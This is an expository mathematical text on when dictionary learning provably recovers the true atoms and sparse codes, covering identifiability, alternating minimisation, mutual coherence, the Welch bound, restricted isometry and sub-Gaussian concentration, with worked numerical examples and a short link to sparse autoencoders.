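# Provable recovery of sparse dictionaries and their codes

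## The problem of recovering a dictionary and its sparse codes

Dictionary learning is the task of finding, from data alone, a set of directions such that each data vector is a weighted sum of only a few of them. The directions are called atoms, the matrix with the atoms as its columns is the dictionary, and the weights for one data vector form its code. Many papers call the task sparse coding because most entries of every code are zero. Engineers use learned dictionaries to remove noise from images and fill in missing parts, and neuroscientists have used them to model early vision. Mathematicians designed wavelet dictionaries by hand, but Gribonval and Schnass (2009) point out in *Dictionary Identification* that with this approach each new class of data may need its own difficult theory. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues,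 2026) begins with dictionary learning, alongside principal and independent component analysis.

A learned dictionary may reconstruct the data well without containing the directions that generated them. This hardly matters for compression, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret the atoms. The theory of dictionary recovery is about when the learned atoms are the true ones.

### Three atoms in the plane

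The theory starts from a model of how the data arose:

y = A∗x∗ + noise.

Each sample y is a vector in ℝⁿ. The true dictionary A∗ has m unit-norm columns and is overcomplete when m > n. The true code x∗ has m entries, at most k of them nonzero. The support of the code is the set of positions of its nonzero entries, and the signed support also records their signs. The learner sees only p samples.

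With n = 2 and m = 3, the atoms could be a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (1/2, √3/2) and a₃ = (−1/2, √3/2), spaced 60 degrees apart. The code (0, 2, 0) then produces the sample (1, √3). If every code has a single non-zero entry and there is no noise, all the samples lie on three lines through the origin, and a scatter plot shows the atoms. Sun, Qu and Wright (2015) similarly note in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* that, for square dictionaries, the samples are mostly scaled copies of the atoms when nearly all codes have one non-zero entry.

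If codes may have up to two non-zero entries, the sample a₂ has two codes, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), because a₂ = a₁ + a₃. A more serious problem is that any two non-parallel vectors in the plane combine to give every point in it, so practically any dictionary fits any data. In a hundred dimensions, samples with two active atoms lie on planes, one for each pair of atoms, and these planes leave almost all of the space empty. The data therefore have a structure that can be found, even if no sample consists of a single atom.

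### Why the joint problem is hard

Suppose someone hands over A∗. Each sample then poses a separate problem, to find a sparse x with A∗x = y, which Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, describe as related to dictionary learning but usually easier. It is not trivial. Finding the code with the fewest non-zero entries is NP-hard in general, as Gribonval and Schnass recall, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance. But if one minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries instead of their number, the problem becomes convex, and when y has a sufficiently sparse code the two problems have the same solution. (A function is convex if its value midway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points; every local minimum is then a global one.)

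If the codes are known instead, fitting the dictionary is an ordinary least-squares problem. The error Σ‖y − Ax‖² is quadratic in A, so given enough varied samples, solving a set of linear equations gives A.

When both the dictionary A and the codes x are unknown, the error depends on their product and is no longer convex. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) notes that the usual objective is convex in the codes for a fixed dictionary and in the dictionary for fixed codes, but not in the two jointly. Without noise, the pairs (A∗, x∗) and (−A∗, −x∗) both reconstruct every sample perfectly. If the error were convex, it would also be zero at their midpoint, but the midpoint is the zero dictionary and the zero code, which reconstruct nothing.

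The sign flip is one of a larger family of changes that leave the samples the same. One can reorder the atoms and the entries of every code to match, or flip the sign of any atom and its coefficients. Three atoms have 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent versions, and m atoms have m! × 2ᵐ. Sun and colleagues note that these equivalent optima are generally isolated from one another, which makes convex relaxation difficult. A relaxation must also allow averages of the optima, and its objective value tends to be at least as good at those meaningless averages as at the true solutions.

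Non-convex problems can still be tractable. Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020), in *From Symmetry to Geometry*, survey problems in which the only local minima are equivalent copies of the true solution. At balanced mixtures of these copies, the objective curves downwards in some direction, so a descent method can escape. They add that the proofs hold under restrictive hypotheses and that counterexamples are easy to construct. Sun and colleagues also report an experiment on photographs. For each image, they learned an orthogonal dictionary from its 8 × 8 patches, starting from 100 random points, and the final objective values differed by less than one part in a thousand. However, equal objective values do not prove that the atoms agree, and photographs have no true dictionary to compare against.

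### Measuring the distance to the truth

Because the data cannot single out one of the equivalent versions, a sensible measure of error has to ignore relabelling and sign flips. Arora and colleagues call A δ-close to A∗ if there are a permutation π and signs σ(i) = ±1 such that

‖σ(i)A_π(i) − A∗_i‖ ≤ δ for every atom i.

In the plane, an estimate of a₁ that points 10 degrees off has an error of about 0.17. The opposite vector has the same error, because we may flip its sign before comparing.

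The measure compares atoms one at a time, but small errors can add up across them. The spectral norm ‖·‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. If all m columns err by δ in the same direction, A − A∗ has spectral norm δ√m. These dictionaries have a spectral norm of order √(m/n), so the collective error can exceed the dictionary's own norm by a factor of order δ√n, or about ten when n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1. Arora and colleagues therefore also use a stricter notion, in which A is (δ, κ)-near to A∗ if it is δ-close and ‖A − A∗‖ ≤ κ‖A∗‖. Their theorems take κ = 2.

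### Alternating between codes and atoms

Each half of the problem is manageable once the other is fixed, so the natural heuristic is to alternate between them. This approach began in vision research, when Olshausen and Field tried to explain in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to localised, oriented patterns. They wrote each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions (the atoms) and defined a cost that added the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on codes that spread their activity over many coefficients. Their algorithm minimised this cost over each patch's coefficients, then updated the basis functions with a small gradient step averaged over many patches. With 192 basis functions and 16 × 16 patches from ten nature photographs, the algorithm settled after roughly 4,000 updates,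 and most of the learned functions resembled the receptive fields of real cells.

In the same letter, Olshausen and Field tested recovery more directly, using artificial images built from components they had chosen: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping striped patches called Gabor functions. From random starting points, the algorithm found the components in all three cases, but no theorem guaranteed that it would. A longer paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), gave particular attention to the overcomplete case.

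Arora and colleagues put the heuristic in a general form. Begin with some dictionary A⁰, and at each step s do two things:

1. Decode. With Aˢ fixed, find for every sample y⁽ⁱ⁾ a sparse x⁽ⁱ⁾ such that Aˢx⁽ⁱ⁾ is approximately y⁽ⁱ⁾.
2. Update. With the codes fixed, set Aˢ⁺¹ = Aˢ − ηgˢ, where η is a step size and gˢ = −2 Σᵢ (y⁽ⁱ⁾ − Aˢx⁽ⁱ⁾)(x⁽ⁱ⁾)ᵀ is the gradient of the squared error.

The formula moves each atom along the residual, the part of the sample missing from the reconstruction, in proportion to the atom's coefficient. Suppose the current estimate of a₁ is 10 degrees off, at (0.98, 0.17), and the sample is 2a₁ = (2, 0). Their inner product gives a coefficient of 1.97, so the reconstruction is (1.94, 0.34) and the residual is (0.06, −0.34). A step with η = 0.05 takes the estimate to about (1.00, 0.11), which is 6 degrees off. The sample −2a₁ would produce the same correction, because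 the coefficient and the residual both change sign.

This works only if decoding picked the right atom. If it had explained the sample with the second atom, the update would have moved that atom towards a₁. Errors in the codes cause errors in the dictionary and vice versa, so it is not obvious that the procedure should converge to anything in particular. In practice it works so well that, as Arora and colleagues observe, practitioners regarded the problem as solved. The simple heuristics ran faster, needed fewer samples and gave better results than the algorithms with proofs, which led the researchers to analyse the heuristics.

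### What the theorems assume about the codes

No theorem of this kind holds for arbitrary data. Arora and colleagues ask the following of the distribution that produces x∗:

- The support contains at most k atoms. Each atom appears with probability of order k/m and each pair with probability of order k²/m², roughly as if the atoms entered independently.
- A non-zero entry has mean zero and variance one, and its mean remains zero whichever other atom is active.
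- Every non-zero entry has magnitude at least C, where C is a constant no greater than one.
- Given the support, the non-zero values are pairwise independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as under some Gaussian distribution.

A simple way to meet all four is to pick k ≥ 2 atoms at random and independently give each a coefficient of +1 or −1 with equal probability.

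The conditions on the codes exclude cases that can occur in practice. If two atoms always appeared together, the samples would reveal the plane they span, but any other pair of directions in that plane would give equally sparse codes. The minimum magnitude C leaves a gap between weakly present atoms and absent ones. The zero-mean condition lets the contributions of other atoms cancel on average, but it excludes codes with no negative entries. The model includes independent Gaussian noise, but the analysis drops it on the argument that noise smaller than the signal has little effect on the algorithm's steps. The dictionary must also satisfy conditions, chiefly incoherence, which means that no two atoms are nearly parallel.

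In *NOODL*, Rambhatla, Li and Haupt (2019) use the same class of codes and justify it by noting that support recovery needs similar conditions even when the dictionary is known. They also suggest that the minimum magnitude could be replaced by a requirement that small values be exponentially rare. Gribonval and Schnass, like Sun and colleagues, use a Bernoulli–Gaussian model, in which each entry is non-zero with a fixed probability and then takes a Gaussian value. These values can be arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no minimum magnitude C, and some samples are not sparse at all. Because the models differ, a sparsity limit proved under one cannot be combined with a sample count proved under another.

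### Three different claims of recovery

A paper that promises to recover a dictionary may be proving any of three things.

One is identifiability, which means that the samples determine the dictionary, up to relabelling and rescaling, because no other dictionary of the same size explains them with equally sparse codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give a proof for k = 1 that fits the example in the plane. Let the samples be a₁, a₂ and a₃, and suppose that a rival dictionary of three atoms also explains each of them with a single atom. Then each aᵢ is a multiple of some rival atom. No two of the samples are parallel, so each is a multiple of a different rival atom. The rival atoms are therefore a₁, a₂ and a₃, reordered and rescaled. For larger k the proof is much harder. It requires a great many samples, and it requires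 that A∗ never send two different k-sparse codes to the same sample, which is the condition that failed in the plane for k = 2. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the conclusion to noisy samples, with an error in the dictionary proportional to the noise. These theorems guarantee that a learner who reconstructs every sample with k-sparse codes has found the true dictionary, but they do not provide a method for finding it.

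Another claim is that the true dictionary is a local minimum of some objective. Gribonval and Schnass took the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients, subject to perfect reconstruction, and proved that a sufficiently incoherent square dictionary is a local minimum with high probability once the number of samples is of order n log n. A descent method that starts close enough to the true dictionary will therefore converge to it. The theorem does not specify how close the start must be or rule out other local minima. In two dimensions, they plotted the objective for 1,000 samples and saw minima only at the true pair of atoms and at the same pair swapped. *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012) later analysed the local minima under noise.

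The most useful guarantee in practice is that a specific algorithm recovers the dictionary in reasonable time. Sun and colleagues prove this for square dictionaries from any starting point, even when a constant fraction of the entries in each code is non-zero. Arora and colleagues prove it for overcomplete dictionaries with much sparser codes. Their alternating algorithm must start fairly close to the true dictionary, with δ below a small multiple of 1/log n, and they give a separate procedure for finding such a starting point. Their guarantee covers only the dictionary. Rambhatla and colleagues have since improved on it with an algorithm that, from a similarly close start, converges to the exact dictionary and codes together.

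If an algorithm is proven to find A∗ from the samples alone, the proof also shows that A∗ is identifiable under the same assumptions. A convergence theorem that assumes a good starting dictionary doesn't establish identifiability, because two different dictionaries could explain the samples, with the algorithm converging to whichever one it starts near.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study neural networks now learn dictionaries with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, trained on the activations of another network, which are the vectors that network computes between its input and its output. The encoder turns an activation vector y into a hidden vector with few non-zero entries, typically by multiplying by a matrix, adding an offset and applying a simple non-linear function. The decoder multiplies the hidden vector by a second matrix to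 approximate y. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the hidden vector sparse, and the columns of the decoder's matrix serve as atoms. Researchers hope that these atoms are the network's features, the directions along which it represents distinct properties of its input, so that a person could read from the sparse code which properties the network has represented. Low reconstruction error alone cannot justify that hope, since practically every dictionary achieved it in the example of two-atom codes in the plane. The recovery theorems might help if they hold for a trained encoder and if real activations resemble the model the theorems assume.

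Arora and colleagues use "decoding" for the step from a sample to its code, which the encoder performs in a sparse autoencoder. Hillar and Sommer avoid this possible confusion by using the terms "coding" and "reconstruction". Below, "decoding" always means estimating x∗ from y.

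## Coherence and cross-talk between atoms

The simplest way to test whether a sample contains an atom is to take their inner product. If the atoms were orthogonal, the inner product with atom i would equal its coefficient. The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be orthogonal, since ℝⁿ has at most n orthogonal directions, so each inner product also includes contributions from the other atoms in the sample.

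The mutual coherence of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its atoms:

μ0 = max |⟨A∗_i, A∗_j⟩| over all pairs i ≠ j.

The coherence μ0 is 0 if the atoms are orthogonal and 1 if two of them are parallel or opposite. For the three atoms in the plane it is 1/2. In high dimensions the best dictionaries have a coherence of order 1/√n, so papers on dictionary learning often use the incoherence parameter μ = √n·μ0 instead. Rambhatla and colleagues assume that μ is at most of order log n. The printed definition in Arora and colleagues omits the absolute value, but it is needed because the data determine atoms only up to sign.

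### Signal and cross-talk

Let A_i be the current estimate of atom i. For a noiseless sample y = A∗x∗, Arora and colleagues split the inner product into two parts:

⟨A_i, y⟩ = ⟨A_i, A∗_i⟩x∗_i + Z_i, where Z_i = Σ_{j≠i} ⟨A_i, A∗_j⟩x∗_j.

The first part is the atom's own signal, which a small error in the estimate barely reduces. If A_i is a unit vector within δ of the true atom, the factor ⟨A_i, A∗_i⟩ is at least 1 − δ²/2, or 0.995 for δ = 0.1. Z_i is the cross-talk, which comes only from the other active atoms.

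Errors in the estimate also change the cross-talk, which matters later for thresholding. If the atoms are known exactly, each inner product in Z_i is at most μ0 in size, so

|Z_i| ≤ (number of other active atoms) × μ0 × (largest coefficient in absolute value).

At most k − 1 other atoms are active if atom i is active, and at most k are if it is not.

This worst case occurs in the plane. The code (1, −1, 0) gives the sample a₁ − a₂ = (1/2, −√3/2). Its inner products with the two active atoms are 1/2 and −1/2, but its inner product with the inactive atom a₃ is −1. The bound on the cross-talk at a₃ is 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1, so this sample attains it. Picking the atom with the largest inner product in absolute value would select a₃. That choice is reasonable, because the sample equals −a₃ and therefore has a sparser code than the one that generated it.

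### When the sparsest code is unique

For a known dictionary, Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, gave the classical guarantee. If a sample has a code with k non-zero entries and

k < (1 + 1/μ0)/2,

then every other code for that sample has more non-zero entries.

This follows from the cross-talk bound. Suppose two different codes give the same sample, and let d be their difference, so that A∗d = 0. Let d_i be the largest entry of d in absolute value, and let s be the number of non-zero entries in d. The inner product of atom i with A∗d is zero, so the cross-talk from the other s − 1 entries must cancel d_i. That cross-talk is at most (s − 1)μ0|d_i|, which is too small to cancel d_i unless s ≥ 1 + 1/μ0. The two codes therefore have at least 1 + 1/μ0 non-zero entries between them, so if one has fewer than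 (1 + 1/μ0)/2, the other has more than (1 + 1/μ0)/2.

For the atoms in the plane, the limit is 1.5 non-zero entries, so recovery is guaranteed for codes with one but not for codes with two, as the example showed.

*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) proves that, under the same condition, two practical methods find the unique code without searching every possible support. One is the convex minimisation of absolute values described earlier. The other, orthogonal matching pursuit, is a greedy method that picks the atom with the largest inner product with the signal, refits the coefficients of all the atoms picked so far, subtracts the result from the signal and repeats. Let X be the largest absolute value of any coefficient. The atom with that coefficient has an inner product of at least X − (k − 1)μ0X in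 absolute value, while an inactive atom reaches at most kμ0X. The method is therefore certain to pick an active atom if 1 − (k − 1)μ0 > kμ0, which rearranges to the classical condition. What remains after the subtraction is still a combination of the same active atoms, so the argument applies again at the next step.

Coherence is a crude summary of a dictionary because it depends only on the most correlated pair of atoms. The spark, which is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, is a sharper measure. A code is the sparsest possible whenever it has fewer than spark/2 non-zero entries, and the proof above amounts to showing that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ0. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives an upper bound of n + 1 on the spark, so this argument can only cover codes with fewer than (n + 1)/2 non-zero entries. Dictionaries with random Gaussian entries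 have a spark of n + 1 with probability one. But finding the spark of a particular dictionary generally requires a search over sets of atoms, whereas computing coherence requires only the inner products of pairs.

### The Welch bound

Squeezing more than n atoms into n dimensions forces some of them to overlap. The Welch bound gives the minimum:

μ0 ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

Strohmer and Heath's *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* derives the lower bound on μ0 from the matrix of all inner products between atoms. This matrix has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most n of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when the total is spread evenly over n eigenvalues, so it is at least m²/n. This sum also equals the sum of the squared inner products, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ0². Therefore m²/n ≤ m + m(m − 1)μ0², and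 solving for μ0 gives the bound.

With twice as many atoms as dimensions (m = 2n), the Welch bound is about 1/√(2n), and it rises only toward 1/√n as m grows. (Bruckstein and colleagues write at one point that coherence can never be below 1/√n. That holds for a pair of orthonormal bases, but the Welch bound, which they also state, allows lower coherence for general dictionaries with m = 2n.) Substituting these values into the classical guarantee limits k to about √(n/2) when m = 2n and about √n/2 when m is much larger. For any overcomplete dictionary of these sizes, a guarantee that uses only coherence therefore covers k up to order √n at most.

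Dictionaries of some sizes cannot meet the Welch bound. Equality requires every pair of atoms to overlap equally and the non-zero eigenvalues to be equal. The three atoms in the plane meet the bound. For five vectors in ℝ³, Strohmer and Heath report that the bound is 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 but the lowest achievable coherence is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45.

### An example with 20,000 atoms

Take n = 10,000 and m = 20,000. The Welch bound is √(10,000 / (10,000 × 19,999)) = 0.00707, which gives k < 71.2.

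A dictionary made of two orthonormal bases comes fairly close. One is the standard basis, whose atoms are "spikes" with a single non-zero coordinate. The other is a Hadamard basis, whose atoms have all their coordinates equal to ±1/√n. Every spike overlaps every Hadamard atom by exactly 1/√n = 0.01.

For atoms pointing in random directions, the inner product of a pair is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01. But with 200 million pairs, the largest overlap is about 2√(ln m / n) = 0.063. This formula gives a slightly high value at this size, and the typical maximum is nearer 0.059, which would allow a k of eight or nine.

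| Dictionary | μ0 | μ | Largest k the classical guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest coherence the Welch bound allows | 0.0071 | 0.71 | 71 |
| Spikes and a Hadamard basis | 0.0100 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Random directions | 0.063 | 6.3 | 8 |

The limit of 50 for spikes and Hadamard atoms is pessimistic. Bruckstein and colleagues show that for a pair of orthonormal bases the sparsest code is unique whenever k < 1/μ0, which here means up to 99. Once k reaches 1/μ0, uniqueness can fail. In four dimensions, where 1/μ0 = 2, the Hadamard atoms (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 add up to (1, 1, 0, 0), which is also the sum of two spikes. For a suitable Hadamard basis in 10,000 dimensions, 100 spikes and 100 Hadamard atoms have the same sum. For unions of several orthonormal bases, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2021) answered yes to an open problem about whether the coherence bounds on the spark are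 tight, in *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases*. *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* (2024) adds another construction that attains such a bound. So for some dictionaries, a guarantee that covers every sparse code cannot get past the √n barrier.

For random dictionaries, the barrier comes from the method of proof. With Gaussian entries the spark is 10,001, so codes with up to 5,000 non-zero entries are unique, but the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness only up to about eight. Practical algorithms also do much better than their guarantees. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random 100 × 200 dictionary with a coherence of 0.424, for which the theorems cover only k = 1. For each k, they generated 100 codes with random supports and Gaussian values, and both algorithms recovered the codes for every k up to 26.

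The worst case occurs only when every other active atom overlaps with atom i by the full μ0 and all the signs line up. Random signs mostly cancel, and the theorems on dictionary learning rely on this cancellation through their sub-Gaussian assumption. *On the linear independence of spikes and sines* (2007) similarly gives separate results for spikes and sine waves chosen at random.

Arora and colleagues require k to be at most a small constant times √n/(μ log n), which is a factor of order log n below the classical limit. They do not give the constant, but even if it were 1, the limit on k at n = 10,000 would be about 11 for spikes and Hadamard atoms and below 2 for random directions. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to how the limit grows with n than as a numerical bound at this size.

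### Restricted isometry and the spectral norm

Theorems on dictionary learning use two other conditions that readers can easily confuse with low coherence. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property if it roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector:

(1 − θ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖A∗v‖² ≤ (1 + θ)‖v‖² for every v with at most s non-zero entries.

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, require the restricted isometry property with s = 2k and θ < 0.1. The difference between two k-sparse codes has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the distance between their samples is at least about 95% of the distance between the codes.

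Restricted isometry rules out groups of atoms that are nearly dependent even though no two of them are close. One such group consists of 100 spikes and 100 Hadamard atoms whose sums are equal. Each pair overlaps by at most 0.01. But the coefficient vector with +1 for every spike and −1 for every Hadamard atom has length √200 and the dictionary maps it to zero, so restricted isometry fails at s = 200.

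Low coherence implies restricted isometry for small s, because θ is at most (s − 1)μ0. With μ0 = 0.01, this bound guarantees θ < 0.1 only up to s = 10, or k = 5. Agarwal and colleagues call restricted isometry strictly weaker than incoherence and note that random sub-Gaussian dictionaries satisfy it with high probability. For such dictionaries, it can hold at a k far larger than the coherence bound guarantees. Their theorem does not benefit from this, because other steps in the proof limit k to order n^(1/6), which is below five at n = 10,000 if the constant is one.

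The spectral-norm condition, ‖A∗‖ = O(√(m/n)), constrains all the atoms at once. The squared norm is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of their inner products. That matrix has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, which sum to m, so the largest is at least m/n. The condition therefore requires the norm to be within a constant factor of its minimum, √(m/n). The dictionary of spikes and Hadamard atoms attains this minimum, with a norm of √2.

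This condition prevents too many atoms from sharing a component along one direction. Suppose each of the 20,000 atoms has an inner product of 0.1 with some unit vector u. The shared component adds only 0.01 to each pairwise overlap, so the coherence can stay near 0.02. But the spectral norm is then at least 0.1 × √20,000 ≈ 14, ten times the minimum. If all the atoms are equally likely to appear and their coefficients are uncorrelated, the samples' variance along u is 100 times that along an average direction. Arora and colleagues need this condition because their update for one atom averages over many samples, which accumulates small contributions from all the other atoms.

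### Two nearly parallel atoms

If we add an atom b to the spikes and Hadamard atoms, 10 degrees away from an existing atom a, the inner product of a and b is cos 10° = 0.985. The coherence therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.985, and the classical guarantee shrinks from k = 50 to k = 1. Restricted isometry fails too, since the vector with +1 for a and −1 for b has length 1.41 but produces a sample of length only 0.17. The spectral norm changes little, because one extra unit vector can raise its square by at most one, from 2 to 3.

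If a sample contains atom a with coefficient 1 but not atom b, its inner product with b is still 0.985, so cross-talk from a alone makes b look almost fully present. If both are active with opposite signs, they nearly cancel, and modest noise can hide them.

The strong overlap between a and b affects fewer samples than the guarantee implies. If b does not also overlap strongly with a third atom, orthogonal matching pursuit still decodes samples that contain neither a nor b, even with dozens of active atoms, because its proof only requires the active atoms to have small overlaps with the other atoms. Coherence doesn't reflect this because it measures only the largest overlap between any two atoms.

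A learner who does not know the dictionary can also merge two atoms into one. A vector halfway between a and b is 5 degrees from each, an error of 0.087. An estimated dictionary that uses this vector for both atoms can therefore be δ-close to the truth with δ = 0.087, even though it fails to distinguish them. With a coherence of 0.1 or less, any two atoms are at least 1.34 apart, even after sign flips, so a merged vector would be at least 0.67 away from one of them.

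## Sub-Gaussian coefficients and concentration

With coefficients of ±1, cross-talk reaches its worst case of kμ0 only if all the contributions have the same sign. If the signs are independent coin flips, 100 contributions all have the same sign with probability 2⁻⁹⁹. The theorems on dictionary learning therefore show that cross-talk is small at every atom in nearly all samples, instead of using the worst-case bound. This requires large coefficients to be rare, and the sub-Gaussian assumption limits how likely they are.

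### Two definitions of a sub-Gaussian variable

A random variable X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if

E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2) for every real λ.

The left-hand side is the moment generating function of X. The exponential gives large values so much weight that the bound can hold for every λ only if such values are very rare. A Gaussian variable with variance σ² meets the bound with equality. For a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, the left-hand side is cosh λ. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, show that σ² = 1 is enough in this case by comparing the power series of cosh λ and exp(λ²/2) term by term. Every bounded variable with mean zero is also sub-Gaussian, but its variance proxy σ² can be far larger than its variance.

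The other definition limits the tail directly:

P(|X| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2σ²)) for every t > 0.

This tail bound follows from the first definition by Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative variable exceeds a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Applied to exp(λX), it gives P(X > t) ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2 − λt) for any positive λ. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = t/σ², where it equals exp(−t²/(2σ²)). The same bound holds for −X, and adding the two gives the factor of 2. Conversely, Rigollet and Hütter (2023) prove in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that a mean-zero variable with this tail satisfies the first definition with proxy 8σ², so the two definitions are equivalent up to a constant factor in the proxy.

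### Weighted sums

Once the support is fixed, the cross-talk at an atom is a weighted sum of coefficients, and the weights are the overlaps. Suppose X₁, …, X_k are independent with mean zero and proxy σ². For any weights w_j,

E[exp(λ Σ w_jX_j)] = Π E[exp(λw_jX_j)] ≤ exp(λ²σ² Σ w_j²/2).

The weighted sum is therefore sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² Σ w_j². The first step uses independence to write the mean of a product as a product of means.

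The worst case for a weighted sum depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, but its tail depends on the sum of their squares. For 100 weights of 0.01, the absolute values sum to 1 and the squares sum to 0.01. With random signs, the weighted sum can be as large as 1 but is typically about √0.01 = 0.1.

### The union bound over atoms

Small cross-talk at one atom is not enough, because a decoder has to decide for all m atoms whether each is present. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. If the cross-talk at every atom has proxy at most σ², then

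P(|Z_i| > t for some i) ≤ 2m exp(−t²/(2σ²)).

The right-hand side equals ε when t = σ√(2 log(2m/ε)), with the natural logarithm. This is where the log m in the recovery theorems comes from. Because the tail falls so quickly, t grows slowly with the number of atoms. For ε = 1%, t is 3.3σ for a single atom, 5.5σ for 20,000 atoms, and only 6.6σ for 20 million.

The union bound does not require the events to be independent, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* also allows dependent variables in its bound on the expected maximum. Bounding cross-talk across all m atoms requires a result that allows dependence, because the same k coefficients produce the cross-talk at every atom.

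### Cross-talk between exactly known atoms

In a random dictionary, the squared overlap of two atoms averages 1/n. The squared overlaps of atom i with k active atoms therefore add up to about k/n, so cross-talk from ±1 coefficients is typically about √(k/n).

For other dictionaries, the spectral norm gives a similar estimate. The squared overlaps of atom i with all the atoms add up to at most ‖A∗‖², which is of order m/n. A random support includes a fraction k/m of this sum on average, which is at most of order k/n. The sum can be larger for some supports, because coherence only limits it to kμ0². In the random dictionary with 20,000 atoms, where μ0 is about 0.063, that limit is 40 times k/n.

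Suppose a decoder uses the same dictionary, with n = 10,000 and coefficients of ±1, and counts an atom as present if its inner product with the sample is at least 0.5 in absolute value. An inactive atom causes a false detection if its cross-talk is at least 0.5 in absolute value. The decoder misses an active atom if the cross-talk has the opposite sign to the atom's coefficient and exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. The worst-case bound rules out both errors only when kμ0 is below 0.5, which allows k up to 7, close to the classical limit of eight.

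If we treat cross-talk as Gaussian with variance k/n, the expected numbers of errors are much lower than the worst case suggests:

| k | Worst-case cross-talk, kμ0 | Typical cross-talk, √(k/n) | False detections per sample | Missed atoms per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00003 |
| 200 | 12.6 | 0.14 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 0.32 | 2,200 | 57 |

At k = 100, the threshold is five standard deviations away, and about one sample in 90 has a false detection. Doubling k brings the threshold to 3.5 standard deviations, which raises the number of false detections about 700-fold. At k = 1,000, more than two-thirds of the atoms the decoder reports are false.

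The Gaussian approximation is good here because the overlaps in a random dictionary are themselves nearly Gaussian. The sub-Gaussian bound is more cautious. At k = 100 it allows up to 0.15 false detections per sample, and combined with the union bound it guarantees perfect support recovery in 99% of samples up to k = 82. That is still ten times the worst-case limit. In general, the condition for a threshold of 0.5 is

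k ≤ n/(8 log(2m/ε)),

so the permitted k grows almost in proportion to n, where the worst-case argument stops at order √n. Arora and colleagues prove that thresholding works up to order n/log n for uniformly random supports, even when the estimated atoms are slightly wrong.

Their main theorem nevertheless requires k to be below order √n/(μ log n). In that range, the worst-case bound would be enough if the atoms were known exactly, because kμ0 is at most a small multiple of 1/log n and the largest coefficient is rarely more than order √(log n). The proof needs concentration because errors in the estimated atoms create overlaps that incoherence does not limit.

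### Coefficients that are never negative

Everything so far relies on positive and negative contributions cancelling. If the coefficients have mean c instead of zero, the average cross-talk for a given support is

c × Σ ⟨A∗_i, A∗_j⟩, summed over the other active atoms j.

This can still be small if the overlaps themselves have mixed signs. They do in a random dictionary, so the counts in the table barely change when every coefficient is +1.

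In the dictionary of spikes and Hadamard atoms, coefficients that share a sign cause trouble for one atom, the Hadamard atom whose coordinates all equal 0.01. If 100 spikes are active with coefficient +1, their cross-talk with this atom is 1, the same as if the atom itself were active with coefficient 1. With random signs, the cross-talk would typically be 0.1 in magnitude. The other Hadamard atoms have as many negative coordinates as positive ones, so most of their cross-talk with randomly chosen spikes cancels even when the coefficients share a sign.

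A component shared by all the atoms causes far more false detections. Suppose the atoms of an otherwise random dictionary share a component that adds 0.01 to every overlap, as in the example for the spectral norm. With 100 coefficients of +1, the cross-talk at each inactive atom is 1, give or take 0.1, and nearly all 19,900 inactive atoms cross the threshold. With random signs, the same dictionary produces about eight false detections. Subtracting the average sample from the data would remove most of the shared part if the number of active atoms hardly varies between samples.

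### Correlated signs

Zero-mean coefficients can still add up if their signs tend to agree. For coefficients with variance one and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the weighted sum is

Σ w_j² + ρ Σ_{j≠l} w_jw_l.

The second sum has about k² terms, so even a small ρ matters if most of the overlaps have the same sign.

Suppose the 100 active spikes form ten groups of ten, and the spikes in each group share one random sign. At the Hadamard atom with equal coordinates, each group contributes +0.1 or −0.1. The standard deviation of the cross-talk rises from 0.1 to 0.32, and the atom crosses the threshold in about 11% of samples. The model of Arora and colleagues excludes this case because it requires any two non-zero coefficients to be independent. In a random dictionary, the overlaps within each group mostly cancel, so the same correlation would have little effect.

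### Heavy tails

If we know only that the coefficients are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, the best general bound is Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of a deviation of at least t to the variance divided by t². At k = 100, this gives 0.01/0.25 = 4% per atom. Over 19,900 inactive atoms, the union bound allows almost 800 false detections per sample, compared with 0.15 under the sub-Gaussian bound.

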